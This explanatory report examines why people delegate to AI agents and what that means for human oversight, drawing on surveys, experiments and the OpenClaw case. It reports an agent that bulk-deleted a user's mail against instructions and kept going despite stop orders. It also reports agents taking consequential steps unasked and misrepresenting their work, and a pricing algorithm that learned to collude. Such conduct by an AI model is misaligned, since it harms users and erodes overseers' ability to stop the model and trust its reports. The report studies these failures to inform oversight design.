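# When users want to hand over control to AI, and what that does to human oversight

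## What is being handed over, and what makes oversight meaningful?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as sending messages, editing files or buying things. Delegation means giving such a system the authority to decide or act, rather than asking it for advice. Oversight means that a person monitors the system and can correct or stop it. Delegation and oversight conflict because many people delegate to save attention, and oversight requires attention.

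Delegation is growing, at least among programmers. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Anthropic of its coding agent, Claude Code. The share of interactions in which users delegated a task rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August 2025. Anthropic sells that agent, and most of the researchers behind the paper work at Microsoft, which also sells agents.

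### Four ways to hand over an inbox

A user with an overfull inbox can hand over different amounts of control to an agent that can read and change it. If the user asks only for advice, the agent lists the messages it would delete, and the user does any deleting. Under delegation with approval, the agent prepares each deletion and then shows an approval prompt, a request that the user allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Under delegation with monitoring, the agent deletes messages without waiting for approval, while the user watches and can interrupt. Under full delegation, the user gives the instruction, leaves, and returns after the agent has finished. At each step, the user has less to do but learns of mistakes later.

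Engineers have ranked degrees of automation for decades. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, gave the field a ten-level scale. At level seven the computer acts without asking but must report what it did, and at level ten it needs nobody's approval for anything. A single level doesn't show which parts of a task are automated, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. For example, an email agent can read and sort every message by itself while the user still does any deleting.

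A newer scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), describes the user's role instead. The user can be an operator, who directs the work; a collaborator, who shares it; a consultant, whom the agent asks for preferences; an approver, who signs off on consequential actions and clears obstacles; or an observer, who can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The paper argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. For example, a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step or let a weak one run alone on a narrow task. If this is right, handing over more control to a better agent is a choice, made by the developer who sets the default or the user who changes it.

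### When advice turned into action

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to review her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". The inbox's size triggered compaction, a step in which the software condenses a long working history to fit the model's limits, and the instruction was lost. OpenClaw began deleting mail in bulk. Screenshots that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described on a blog show Yue asking at 6:00 pm what was going on, then sending three orders to stop by 6:03, while the agent's commands kept running. One command was meant to delete everything older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. Messages from her phone had no effect, so she ran to the computer that hosted the agent and stopped it there.

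The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Press accounts such as Krebs on Security (2026) draw on Yue's own posts, so the evidence is one witness's account and screenshots. The case is an illustration and doesn't show how often such incidents happen.

Yue asked for advice but got something close to full delegation. This could happen because an agent's authority includes both what the user permits in words and what the software can technically do. She withheld permission to delete, but the agent still had the access to do it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, make the same distinction for agents in general. If a user limits an agent to one folder through a technical setting, a program can check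 every file access against that limit. A rule written in ordinary language works only as long as the model complies with it, which Wang and colleagues liken to asking the agent to promise to behave. With read-only access to the mailbox, the agent could not have deleted any email, even after Yue's instruction was lost.

Even when delegation works, users hand over more than the task. Mittal and colleagues point out that users write short, loose instructions ("fix a piece of code"), so the agent also decides how to do the job and how to report on it. Overreach, an action beyond what the user asked for or would have authorised, begins with what the instructions leave unspecified. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 6,623 reported failures in delegated work. In 276 of them (4.2%) the agent took a consequential step without asking, and in 52 (0.8%) it stepped outside its assigned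 role, for instance by rewriting a document when the user had wanted recommendations. These percentages are shares of complaints rather than failure rates, because people post about what annoys them and cannot report what they never noticed.

### Trust is not delegation

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will do the job well, whereas delegation is the act of transferring authority to it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, which also develops agents, describes delegation as an assignment of authority and responsibility that involves a judgement of risk. It treats trust as one factor that moderates that judgement. Either can occur without the other. Someone may trust an agent's prose completely and still write to an old friend unaided. Someone else may distrust the agent but let it handle 400 waiting messages because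 a meeting starts in ten minutes.

Trust can also be well founded on one task and misleading on the next. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks and had gained Yue's trust on small tasks. By Yue's account, the size of the real inbox triggered compaction. The earlier results were good evidence of how the agent handled the test inbox, but not of how it would handle the real one. Researchers therefore can't use a questionnaire on trust as a substitute for a record of what people actually hand over.

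Taking back control means stopping, correcting or overruling a system after delegating to it, or no longer delegating to it. An override is narrower, because the person only replaces one of the system's decisions with their own, as when a user moves a message back out of the bin. Withdrawing the agent's access to the mailbox goes further. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes building withdrawal in from the start by making delegation a right to act between two set times. The right would expire automatically, and the owner could revoke it early. An agent given access until midnight would then lose it even if the user had forgotten about it.

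### Four conditions for effective oversight

Meaningful oversight requires more than putting someone in charge of watching. Critics worry that human oversight can serve mainly to legitimise flawed systems, so a useful account has to distinguish real oversight from the appearance of it. The interdisciplinary paper *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) starts from the purpose of oversight, which it takes to be reducing risk. It defines a person's oversight as effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The paper treats "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms.

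Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button. Yue's phone gave her a pseudo-option, because she could send "stop" but the deletions continued. The host computer's keyboard gave her real causal power, though she had to run through the house to reach it. An option must also last long enough to use, so a split-second chance to object hardly counts.

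Epistemic access means knowing enough to act well: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would do. Yue could see the commands and recognise them as wrong, which puts her ahead of most users. A more typical user of an email agent reads at the end of the day that it has cleared 200 newsletters, and has no way of telling that one of them was an invoice. The report may also be false. In 679 (10.3%) of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected, the agent misrepresented what it had done. In a follow-up survey, they showed 73 experienced users short scenarios of such failures, and the failures that participants rated most severe were also those they judged hardest to notice. The survey measured perceptions rather than actual detection rates, but if those perceptions are roughly right, users are least able to notice the failures that would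 harm them most.

Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean that the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes being able to keep paying attention. Their example is someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's attention would wander. A user who has allowed forty deletions and is about to approve another has much the same difficulty. This decline in attention over many approval prompts is called approval fatigue. Self-control therefore depends partly on the work itself. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which discusses findings from design workshops alongside the four conditions, accordingly recommends making the overseer's task stimulating and leaving the overseer some autonomy.

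Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk and gives due weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must check a hiring system for unfairness but is also responsible for inviting only the strongest candidates; the second duty can undermine the first. Conflicting motives can also arise when people oversee an agent in their own inbox, even though nobody wants to lose their own mail. An employee whose manager counts answered messages has a reason to approve quickly, and someone who bought an agent to avoid thinking about email has a weaker reason to do the same.

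This argument is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues present it as one workable account among several. They deliberately leave words like "sufficient" vague because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of control. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. On their account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so a person who lacks one of them is a poor candidate for blame. An experiment about a drone crash in *Don't blame me* (2026) is consistent with this. Participants who had overseen the system without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than participants who had one. Because the result concerns what people felt, it doesn't show how well they would have prevented a crash.

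Yue's arrangement would have looked adequate on paper because it had a rule requiring confirmation, a running display of the agent's commands and a channel for sending orders. But the rule disappeared, the display showed deletions only once they were under way, and orders sent through the channel interrupted nothing. Oversight can also fail even when every control works, if the user approves each action without reading it. Feng and colleagues call this rubber stamping and list it among the open problems of the approver's role.

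### Before, during and after the action

Oversight can happen before, during or after an action, and the conditions are harder to meet at some of these points than at others. Before the action, a user can limit which folders the agent may touch, read its plan or answer an approval prompt. During the action, the user can watch and interrupt. Tomašev and colleagues note that this monitoring may be continuous, periodic or triggered by particular events. Afterwards, the user can read the log, restore anything the agent should not have deleted and tighten the settings.

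When a person needs to check an agent's work depends largely on whether the action can be undone. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one. A bad draft does no harm until it is sent, so a check at the end of the day is enough. A message to a client can't be recalled once sent, so it has to be checked first. Deletion falls in between, because it can be undone until the bin is emptied. Interrupting the agent is most useful when the agent is slow or the job is long, and Yue's four messages in three minutes show how little time a person may have.

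Current products tend to use checks made in advance. Wang and colleagues examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 16 had settings that limit an agent's scope, 15 had approval of individual actions and 14 had written policies. They judge that each of these either burdens users too much or protects them too little.

### Who the overseer may be

An agent on a work account has overseers besides the user. The employer decides which mailboxes agents may connect to and can read the logs. The provider can change the agent's defaults, fix a broken stop command, or switch a feature off for everyone. A regulator cannot stop an agent from deleting emails in the moment, but it can investigate an incident and, where the law allows, require working controls.

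Neither the provider, the user nor the employer is well placed to meet all four conditions. The provider has great causal power over the software but almost no way of knowing that a message from an unfamiliar address was the one the user had been waiting for. The user knows this but cannot rewrite the software. The employer may have one administrator for hundreds of agents, which raises the question of how many agents one person can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue. Tomašev and colleagues call this "span of control", a term from management theory. Intentions also differ, since a provider that earns money from use has a reason to limit interruptions. Sterz and colleagues allow responsibility to be shared, so an overseer and the organisation deploying the system can both answer for the same risk if both meet the conditions. A careless user therefore cannot use the provider's safeguards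 as an excuse, and a provider whose stop command fails is still responsible even if the user clicked "allow".

### What the evidence has to show

Whether demand for delegation weakens oversight depends on what people want, what they do and what they are able to do. Surveys and choice experiments can measure what people want, including whether they would rather keep a decision or give it away and how many interruptions they will tolerate. Usage records show what people do, but most belong to companies that sell agents and choose what to publish. Measuring what people are able to do requires a test in which something goes wrong and a person has to notice it and stop it in time. Evidence about one of these cannot replace evidence about another. Yue, for example, wanted to confirm every deletion and was watching when the deletions began, but she could not stop them from her phone.

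## Do people prefer to decide for themselves or let an algorithm decide?

Researchers can ask people in a survey whether they like being in control, but the answers have no financial consequences. Experimental economists therefore have people make choices with money at stake. Participants can make a decision themselves or delegate it to another person or a program, and they have some idea of what each option will pay. Someone who cared only about money would delegate whenever the other party was likely to do better. When participants keep the decision anyway, the money they forgo is a rough measure of how much they value deciding for themselves.

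### Putting a price on control

The control premium is the expected payoff a person gives up to decide for themselves. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) measured it with a quiz in *The Control Premium*. An earlier working paper with the same title, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), describes the procedure. Each participant previewed questions from two quizzes, one that she would take and one that a randomly assigned partner would take, and estimated the chance of a correct answer to each question. She then made ten choices between a bet that paid $20 if she answered one of her questions correctly and a bet that paid $20 if her partner answered one of his correctly. The screen showed her estimates for both questions but did not show the questions again.

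The estimates separate the wish for control from overconfidence. Someone who gives herself a 70% chance and her partner 50% will bet on herself even if she cares only about money. If her real chance is 40%, she has misjudged her ability, but she hasn't knowingly given up money for control. Betting on herself counts as paying for control only if she thinks her partner has the better chance.

Suppose a participant gives herself a 50% chance and her partner 55%. The bet on herself is worth 0.50 × $20 = $10 on average, and the bet on her partner is worth 0.55 × $20 = $11, so betting on herself costs her $1. If she put her partner's chance at 60%, betting on herself would cost her $2. If she would bet on herself in the first case but on her partner in the second, her control premium is between $1 and $2.

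In the working paper, the average premium was between $0.62 and $1.19, depending on how the researchers estimated each person's switching point. The lower figure uses a premium of zero for anyone who never knowingly took the worse bet. The average bet earned about $8, so participants gave up 8% to 15% of what they could expect to win. In the published version, participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of decisions, whereas people with the same beliefs who cared only about money would have done so in 56.4%. Owens and colleagues suspect the true premium is higher, because few people will pick the worse bet while their own estimates are on the screen.

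Participants varied a lot around the average. By the stricter method, 45 of the 69 participants whose choices fitted a consistent switching point had no premium, 18 paid to keep control, and six paid to get rid of it. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp measured how much people value making a choice when it has no practical benefit. A majority valued it, but a substantial minority were averse to it. For people in that minority, handing an inbox to an agent is attractive even before it has saved them any time.

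### Algorithm against person, algorithm against self

In the quiz, participants chose between relying on themselves and relying on another person. When the alternative is software, researchers have reported two opposite tendencies. Algorithm aversion means avoiding an algorithm even when it performs better than the alternative, while algorithm appreciation means giving an algorithm's judgement more weight than a person's. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes an influential 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people forgive an AI's errors less readily than a person's, and a widely noted 2019 paper by Logg, Minson and Moore, which found that people preferred advice from AI to advice from humans.

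Participants faced different choices in these studies. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports that in one of Logg, Minson and Moore's experiments, 88% of participants chose an algorithm's recommendation over another person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's participants chose whether to use an algorithm. People generally give advice less weight than their own judgement, whoever it comes from, so they are less likely to choose an algorithm over their own opinion than over a stranger's.

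One person can show both tendencies without being inconsistent. A user might prefer to sort her own email rather than delegate it, but prefer an email agent to a human assistant because she doesn't want a colleague reading her messages. Researchers will record algorithm appreciation if they have her choose between the agent and the assistant. They will record algorithm aversion if the choice is between the agent and her own judgement, provided the agent is better at the job.

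In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. They measured each participant's willingness to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Many seem to have preferred to decide for themselves, with the AI as their second choice and the other person as their last. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent distrust of AI may largely be a general preference for making one's own decisions.

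If they are right, making agents more trustworthy will increase adoption less than developers hope, because some users would be just as reluctant to delegate to a competent human. But under-delegation is weaker evidence of a wish for control than choosing a bet that one has rated less likely to win. A participant who hears that the agent does better on average may still believe that she would do better than the agent.

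People sometimes prefer to let an algorithm decide. TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary of work at a Swiss economics institute, describes an experiment in which participants could let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them. Most were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that picked the lottery with the highest expected value. Clearly fewer delegated to one that tried to infer from their earlier choices what they would have picked. This may be because people mind handing over a calculation less than handing over a judgement about what they want. An agent that books a hotel or answers a friend's message has to make many judgements about what its user wants.

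People also weigh control against other things they want. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, asked 211 British participants to imagine investing a tenth of their monthly income through either an algorithm or a human expert. Each option had an expected return of 3% or 21%, and either left the final say to the participant or moved the money automatically. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average answer was 3.75, statistically indistinguishable from the neutral midpoint of 4. Raising the algorithm's return from 3% to 21% moved the average from 2.57 to 4.97, while giving participants the final say over the algorithm's decision moved it only from 3.49 to 3.99.

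The experiment supports the idea that people trade control against benefits, and that a large enough benefit can outweigh control. It doesn't show that returns matter five times as much as control in general, because an extra 18 percentage points a year is an enormous return, and a smaller one would have had a smaller effect. The investment was also imaginary, though the researchers later repeated the design with £1 of real money.

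The MIT article reports on a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier results, of 163 studies of people's preferences between AI and humans. The researchers propose that these preferences depend on how capable people think the AI is and how far the decision calls for personal treatment. Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), argues that consumers' resistance to AI varies strongly with context, is changing rapidly and is often an artefact of research methods. Both conclusions cast doubt on the idea that people have a fixed, general aversion to algorithms. However, a preference between AI and humans is mostly about choosing between an AI agent and a human assistant, whereas a user deciding whether to let an agent into her inbox is usually comparing it with doing the work herself.

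### An adviser or a delegate?

Many products offer options between doing a task entirely by hand and handing it over completely. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared three such arrangements in an online experiment with 243 participants. Four of the five researchers work at Google DeepMind, and the fifth did the work there as an intern. The experiment used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, so their employer sells the kind of assistance they tested.

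Participants played a bargaining game in groups of three. Each player held chips of several colours and did not know what the chips were worth to the others. On each turn one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two accepted or declined. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model. An "Advisor" suggested a move, which the player could accept or change. A "Coach" commented on a move the player had drafted. A "Delegate" made the move itself, and the player could not change or veto it. Players could also choose to act without the AI on any turn.

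Afterwards, 44% of participants said they would choose the Advisor if they played again. Slightly more wanted no AI at all (21%) than wanted the Delegate (19%), and 15% chose the Coach. One participant who preferred the Advisor explained, "I also like that I still have full control."

But the Delegate appeared to produce the best results. Zhu and colleagues scored each group by the share of the largest possible joint gain it achieved. Groups without AI had reached about 54% in an earlier study. Access to the Delegate raised the score by an estimated 8.4 percentage points, against 2.6 for the Coach and 0.6 for the Advisor. Only the Delegate's effect was statistically significant (p = 0.033), and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). Because the groups without AI came from the earlier study, participants were also not randomly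 assigned to play with or without help. The Delegate's advantage is therefore suggestive and needs replication.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the Delegate's advantage to what they call a human filter. When players asked the Advisor for a proposal, they changed it 29% of the time, more often to make the trade smaller than to make it larger. Only 31% of the Coach's users revised their offer after receiving its comments. The Delegate's good proposals reached the other players unaltered.

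The figures for individual trades only partly fit the explanation that players water down the Advisor's suggestions. Advisor and Delegate games had similar numbers of accepted AI offers (158 and 160), with similar average joint gains (3.20 and 3.29). The larger difference was in offers that players made by hand, which yielded an average of 2.68 in Advisor games and 3.11 in Delegate games. Watering down the Advisor's suggestions cannot directly cause that difference. The researchers suggest that the Delegate's bolder offers improved the trades available to everyone, but acknowledge that the better bargainers may have chosen to play by hand when the only alternative was the Delegate.

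Participants also had good reason to want to check the AI's moves, because the instructions deliberately left out that it outperformed people at this game. The gap between 44% and 19% should therefore not be read as a control premium. Their behaviour also differed much less than their stated preferences. On average, players used the AI for 55% of their proposals when they had the Advisor and for 49% when the Delegate was the only help on offer, even though most of them would not have picked full delegation. A product that offers only full delegation may therefore get a good deal of use from people who would have preferred to keep a veto.

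### What a right to override does to uptake

If people dislike giving up control, letting them keep some of it should make them more willing to use an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants read short profiles of American high-school students and forecast how each had ranked in a national maths test. They could rely on a statistical model or on their own judgement. They were more willing to use the imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, although their adjustments made the forecasts less accurate.

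*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect among participants who competed with each other. Its 300 participants ran firms that sold the same product. Each market had two firms and 60 simulated customers, who bought from the cheaper firm and would pay at most 4. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 a round, but a firm that undercut its rival could take the whole market for that round. A third of the participants set every price themselves. Another third could hand all pricing to an algorithm for a whole game, with no way to intervene. The rest could adopt the algorithm and still replace its price in any round.

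About 53% of participants adopted the algorithm when they had to give up all control, and adoption was 29 percentage points higher when they could override it. Adoption fell in both cases as participants gained experience over five games.

Some of that difference probably doesn't come from a preference for control. A participant loses nothing by adopting an algorithm they can ignore, so even someone who cares only about money should take it. Full delegation was risky. When one firm delegated and its rival priced by hand, the delegating firm earned 57 a round on average and the rival earned 95, often by repeatedly undercutting the algorithm. A participant who had experienced this had a financial reason to refuse the next time.

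The option to override attracted more people to the algorithm, but they gave it less authority than the group without an override did. The algorithm's price was filled in for them, and they accepted or changed it every round. In the inbox example, this is closer to an agent that prepares each deletion and waits for approval than to one that works alone.

Participants also used the override often, and earned less as a result. When both firms had fully delegated, each earned 120 a round. When both had adopted the algorithm with an override, each earned about 69. To keep prices high, the algorithm charged 4 as long as both firms did. If one firm undercut the other, the algorithm recommended a price of 1 as a punishment and returned to 4 only after both firms had charged 1 in the same round. If everyone followed this rule, a punishment would last about one round. But participants often refused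 to go down to 1, so the algorithm kept recommending it, in one case for 21 rounds.

Customers gained from these overrides. The algorithm had learned to collude by keeping prices above the competitive level, and by the last game prices were lower than in markets with no algorithm. Whether human intervention made things worse therefore depends on whose interests count. Nobody in the experiment was trying to protect customers, though, so their gain was a side effect of the overrides rather than a result of oversight on their behalf.

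Sele and Chugunova tested whether people who can intervene correct errors. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, made 20 forecasts in the same maths-test task. Participants learned that a statistical model and another person were both wrong by 15 to 20 percentile points on average, then chose which one's recommendations to use. The chosen recommendation automatically became the final answer for one group, while the other group could change it first.

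Participants chose an algorithm's forecast over another person's in 66% of cases when they couldn't adjust the forecast, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. The option to adjust therefore made the algorithm more popular, even though participants could adjust the person's forecast too. Because the alternative was always another person, these figures don't show how many participants would have preferred their own unaided forecast.

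However, participants' changes made the final forecasts less accurate on average. They were less likely to adjust a recommendation when its error was large than when it was small, and when they did adjust a badly wrong one, they tended to make smaller changes. Someone who is supposed to catch mistakes should do the opposite. Participants had little chance to learn that their changes were reducing accuracy, because the researchers gave them no feedback on it. Such feedback is often missing from real decisions about admissions or hiring too.

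### Oversight or reassurance?

Participants who could adjust the recommendations were more confident in their forecasts than those who could not (48 points out of 100 against 41), although their forecasts were slightly worse. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a right to override can reassure people without protecting them. Of the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out, the override gave participants causal power, because they could change any answer. It did not give them epistemic access, because they had only a student's profile and the recommended number, and no good way to tell which recommendations were badly wrong.

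Another explanation is that people want to contribute to the result. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* calls this a preference for authorship and uses it to explain the finding that people will accept a much better forecaster if they can slightly change its forecast. A person with this preference is satisfied once she has made a change, whether or not it corrected an error. A designer who wants to increase uptake therefore doesn't need to check whether users' changes correct errors, and an edit button may be enough even if users lack the information they need to edit well.

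Higher uptake also makes oversight harder. Suppose 100 people consider using a system that will make one serious mistake for each user. If 53 adopt it without an override, 53 mistakes will go uncorrected. If an override raises the number of adopters to 82, as in the pricing experiment, they must catch 29 of the system's 82 mistakes, or about 35%, just to keep the number of uncorrected ones at 53. This leaves out the mistakes people would have made without the system. If the system is much better than they are, wider use may be worthwhile even if they catch none of its mistakes, but then the benefit comes from the system's quality, and the override mainly gets people to accept it.

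Overriding an algorithm's proposed trade can be reasonable, because the person may be pursuing a goal that the experimenter didn't score. Zhu and colleagues point out that the modest, even-handed trades people favour can build trust between partners who will deal with each other again, which a nine-turn game cannot reward. Similarly, a user who rewrites an email agent's efficient reply to make it friendlier has made the agent's work worse if it is measured by speed, but she is entitled to choose the tone of her own emails.

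The experiments also tested only errors that are hard to spot. A forecast that is wrong by 20 percentile points looks much like one that is wrong by 5, and participants had to find the bad forecasts among many ordinary ones. Almost any user would see that something was wrong if an agent started to delete their entire mailbox, and that one event could do more harm than many clumsy edits. None of these studies included a rare, obvious and very harmful failure, so they don't show how valuable an override is when one happens.

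People want to keep the option of deciding for themselves. The vast majority of Sele and Chugunova's participants thought that a human should almost always monitor algorithmic decisions. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), which covers everyday life and work, participants were willing to let AI do substantial parts of a task while they kept oversight, approval or the final decision, although their willingness varied widely between tasks. These findings show that people want to keep authority, but not how often they would use it. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants with that authority used it least where the errors were largest.

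## Which tasks and motives make people hand over more?

How much authority people want to keep depends on the task. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents in nine areas of life. Each respondent considered one randomly chosen task from each area and rated how much of it they would want an AI system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it), if it could do the whole task.

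Travel had the highest average (2.40), followed by communication (2.37), learning (2.26), household management (2.09), personal finance (2.07), work (1.96), physical health (1.95) and creative work (1.93). Mental health and emotional support was well behind at 1.51.

Respondents disagreed more than the averages suggest. In personal finance, 17.0% wanted AI to do everything and 18.7% wanted it to do nothing. Communication, the area closest to an email agent's work, had the largest share who would hand over the entire task, at only 25.3%. Wanting an agent also didn't mean being willing to pay much for it. Across all areas, the median respondent would pay $5 a month, and about 30% of answers were zero.

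All respondents had used AI and 61.9% viewed it positively, so the general public would probably want to delegate less. The tasks were also hypothetical, and respondents had never seen these agents make mistakes.

### What raises and lowers the wish to delegate

The researchers then estimated how each factor was related to the wish to delegate, holding the others constant. Trust had the strongest association. Respondents who trusted the agent one point more, on a five-point scale, wanted to delegate 0.47 points more. The wish to delegate was 0.16 points higher among respondents who had already used AI for the task, and it rose 0.07 points with each extra point of expected savings. It fell 0.08 points with each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling.

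These are associations, and the one for trust may be inflated. Respondents rated their trust in an imagined agent and their wish to delegate to it in the same sitting, so anyone who liked the idea would tend to rate both highly.

Privacy concern was greatest in mental health and personal finance, but it had no independent association with the wish to delegate. It may still make people less willing to delegate by lowering their trust. If someone distrusts an agent because it could pass on their bank details, that effect would appear as an effect of trust in an analysis that holds trust constant.

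*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 844 tasks from 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations. Workers' average desire for automation was above the midpoint of a five-point scale for 46.1% of tasks, but reached 4 or more for only 7.1%. When workers favoured automating a task, their most common reason was to free time for more valuable work (69.4% of favourable responses). Other reasons included repetitiveness (46.6%) and stress (25.5%).

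Workers were less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed, much as people in the survey of everyday life were less willing when they feared losing fulfilment. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks scored above the midpoint. One worker in that sector wanted AI to remove tedious steps from the workflow but added, "No content creation."

Shao and colleagues asked 52 AI experts to rate how well existing systems could automate each task, and the ratings were only weakly correlated with which tasks workers wanted to hand over (0.17, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Agents have become much more capable since the data were collected in early 2025. Some reluctance may have faded, because 45% of the workers who voiced concerns mentioned a lack of trust in AI's accuracy or reliability. Better performance would do less to persuade people who enjoy the task, such as an illustrator who likes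 drawing.

### Bounded autonomy

Many people want AI to do much of the work while they keep the final say over consequential steps, an arrangement that *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* calls bounded autonomy. One respondent wanted an agent to coordinate available times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

Surveys of shoppers show a similar division between preparing a decision and making it. Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 US consumers and found that 31% would let AI narrow their choices of household supplies. According to the version of Gartner's announcement on Clover Infotech, no more than 11% would let it make the purchase decision, even in lower-stakes categories. In an Accenture survey reported by Chain Store Age, 32% would let an agent make the final choice within limits such as price, if they made the payment themselves. Only 9% would let it complete the purchase.

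Spending limits don't seem to reassure most people about letting AI agents pay. In Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*, three-quarters of consumers were uncomfortable with an agent that buys and pays by itself, even if they could set limits and rules in advance. Age makes a large difference, though. Practical Ecommerce cites an Ipsos survey of 1,500 US adults in which 27% of people born between 1997 and 2012 would let an agent choose and buy without approval, compared with 4% of those born between 1946 and 1980. These are commercial firms, and several advise companies on where to invest in AI, but their surveys consistently show that far more people want help choosing than want an agent to buy for them.

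There is less evidence that people specifically want to approve an agent's actions. The everyday-life survey classified 2,156 written comments on how respondents wanted AI to perform a task. Respondents asked for assistance in 66.2% of comments, for the AI to do the task itself in 48.0%, and for both in 25.6%. They explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision in only 8.8%. That figure is probably too low, because the question didn't mention approval and some people may have taken it for granted. It also leaves out anyone who wanted no AI involvement. Still, people who ask for help with a task aren't necessarily asking to approve each important step.

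Shao and colleagues' survey also doesn't separate how much control workers want from what they think AI can do. On its five-level scale of human involvement, workers in 47 of the 104 occupations most often chose an equal partnership with AI. On 47.5% of tasks, workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The paper treats these choices as desires, but the question was how much collaboration "would be needed" to complete the task effectively. A worker who underestimates AI would give the same answer as one who wants to stay involved. Some of the gap could therefore close as workers see what agents can do, without any change in how much control they want.

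### Delegating to avoid a decision

People also delegate for reasons that have little to do with efficiency. A user who has put off answering a friend's request for a loan may hand the message to an agent to avoid deciding whether to lend the money, even though the reply would take two minutes to write.

Dykstra, Exley and Niederle (2022), in *When Do Individuals Give Up Agency?*, measured this motive with small investment problems. In most of them, the options were a safe return and several gambles. Participants could pay 25 cents to choose for themselves, or accept for free the choice of another participant, called Pat. They knew that Pat tended to make common choices, but they didn't know what Pat had picked.

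Participants who were seeing a problem for the first time let Pat decide 55% of the time. Among those who had already solved the same problem once, the rate was 46% if keeping control meant choosing again and 31% if their earlier choice would stand. Both of these groups had seen the problems before and faced the same fee, so the 15-point gap between them comes from having to make a new decision. That gap accounts for almost two-thirds of the difference between 55% and 31%.

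Saving time doesn't seem to explain much of this. The two experienced groups took about the same time to finish, and the gap remained when the researchers excluded the fastest tenth of participants. In another version, participants gave up the choice even to a computer that picked an option at random. They did so 36% of the time when keeping the choice meant having to decide, compared with 21% when an earlier choice would stand.

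The stakes were only a few dollars and nobody delegated to an AI agent, but the result suggests that the control premium depends on the effort of deciding as well as on how much people value being in charge. Someone may be unwilling to let an agent reverse a decision she has already made, but happy to let it make one she has been dreading.

### Delegating to shed responsibility

A decision can be even harder when other people will bear the consequences. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked participants to choose between a real donation of $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria and one of $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could instead delegate the choice to another participant or to an AI, depending on their group. Anyone who delegated would never learn which charity received the money.

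In the first experiment, with 800 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was a person. In a second experiment with broader samples from Germany and the US, 27.8% delegated to an AI and 18.3% to a person. Most people in both experiments kept the decision, but those who found it difficult were much more likely to delegate it. In the second experiment, 41.0% of participants who rated the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 16.8% of those who rated it very easy.

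To test whether people were shedding responsibility, Hüholt and Szech made the donation hypothetical for some participants. Participants were more likely to delegate to the AI when the donation was real (29.7%, against 25.9% when it was hypothetical), but less likely to delegate to a person (15.9%, against 20.7%). Those who could delegate to the AI also rated its moral abilities slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5, against 2.63). Those who could delegate to a person showed no such difference. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people who want to escape a hard choice persuade themselves that the AI is good at making it.

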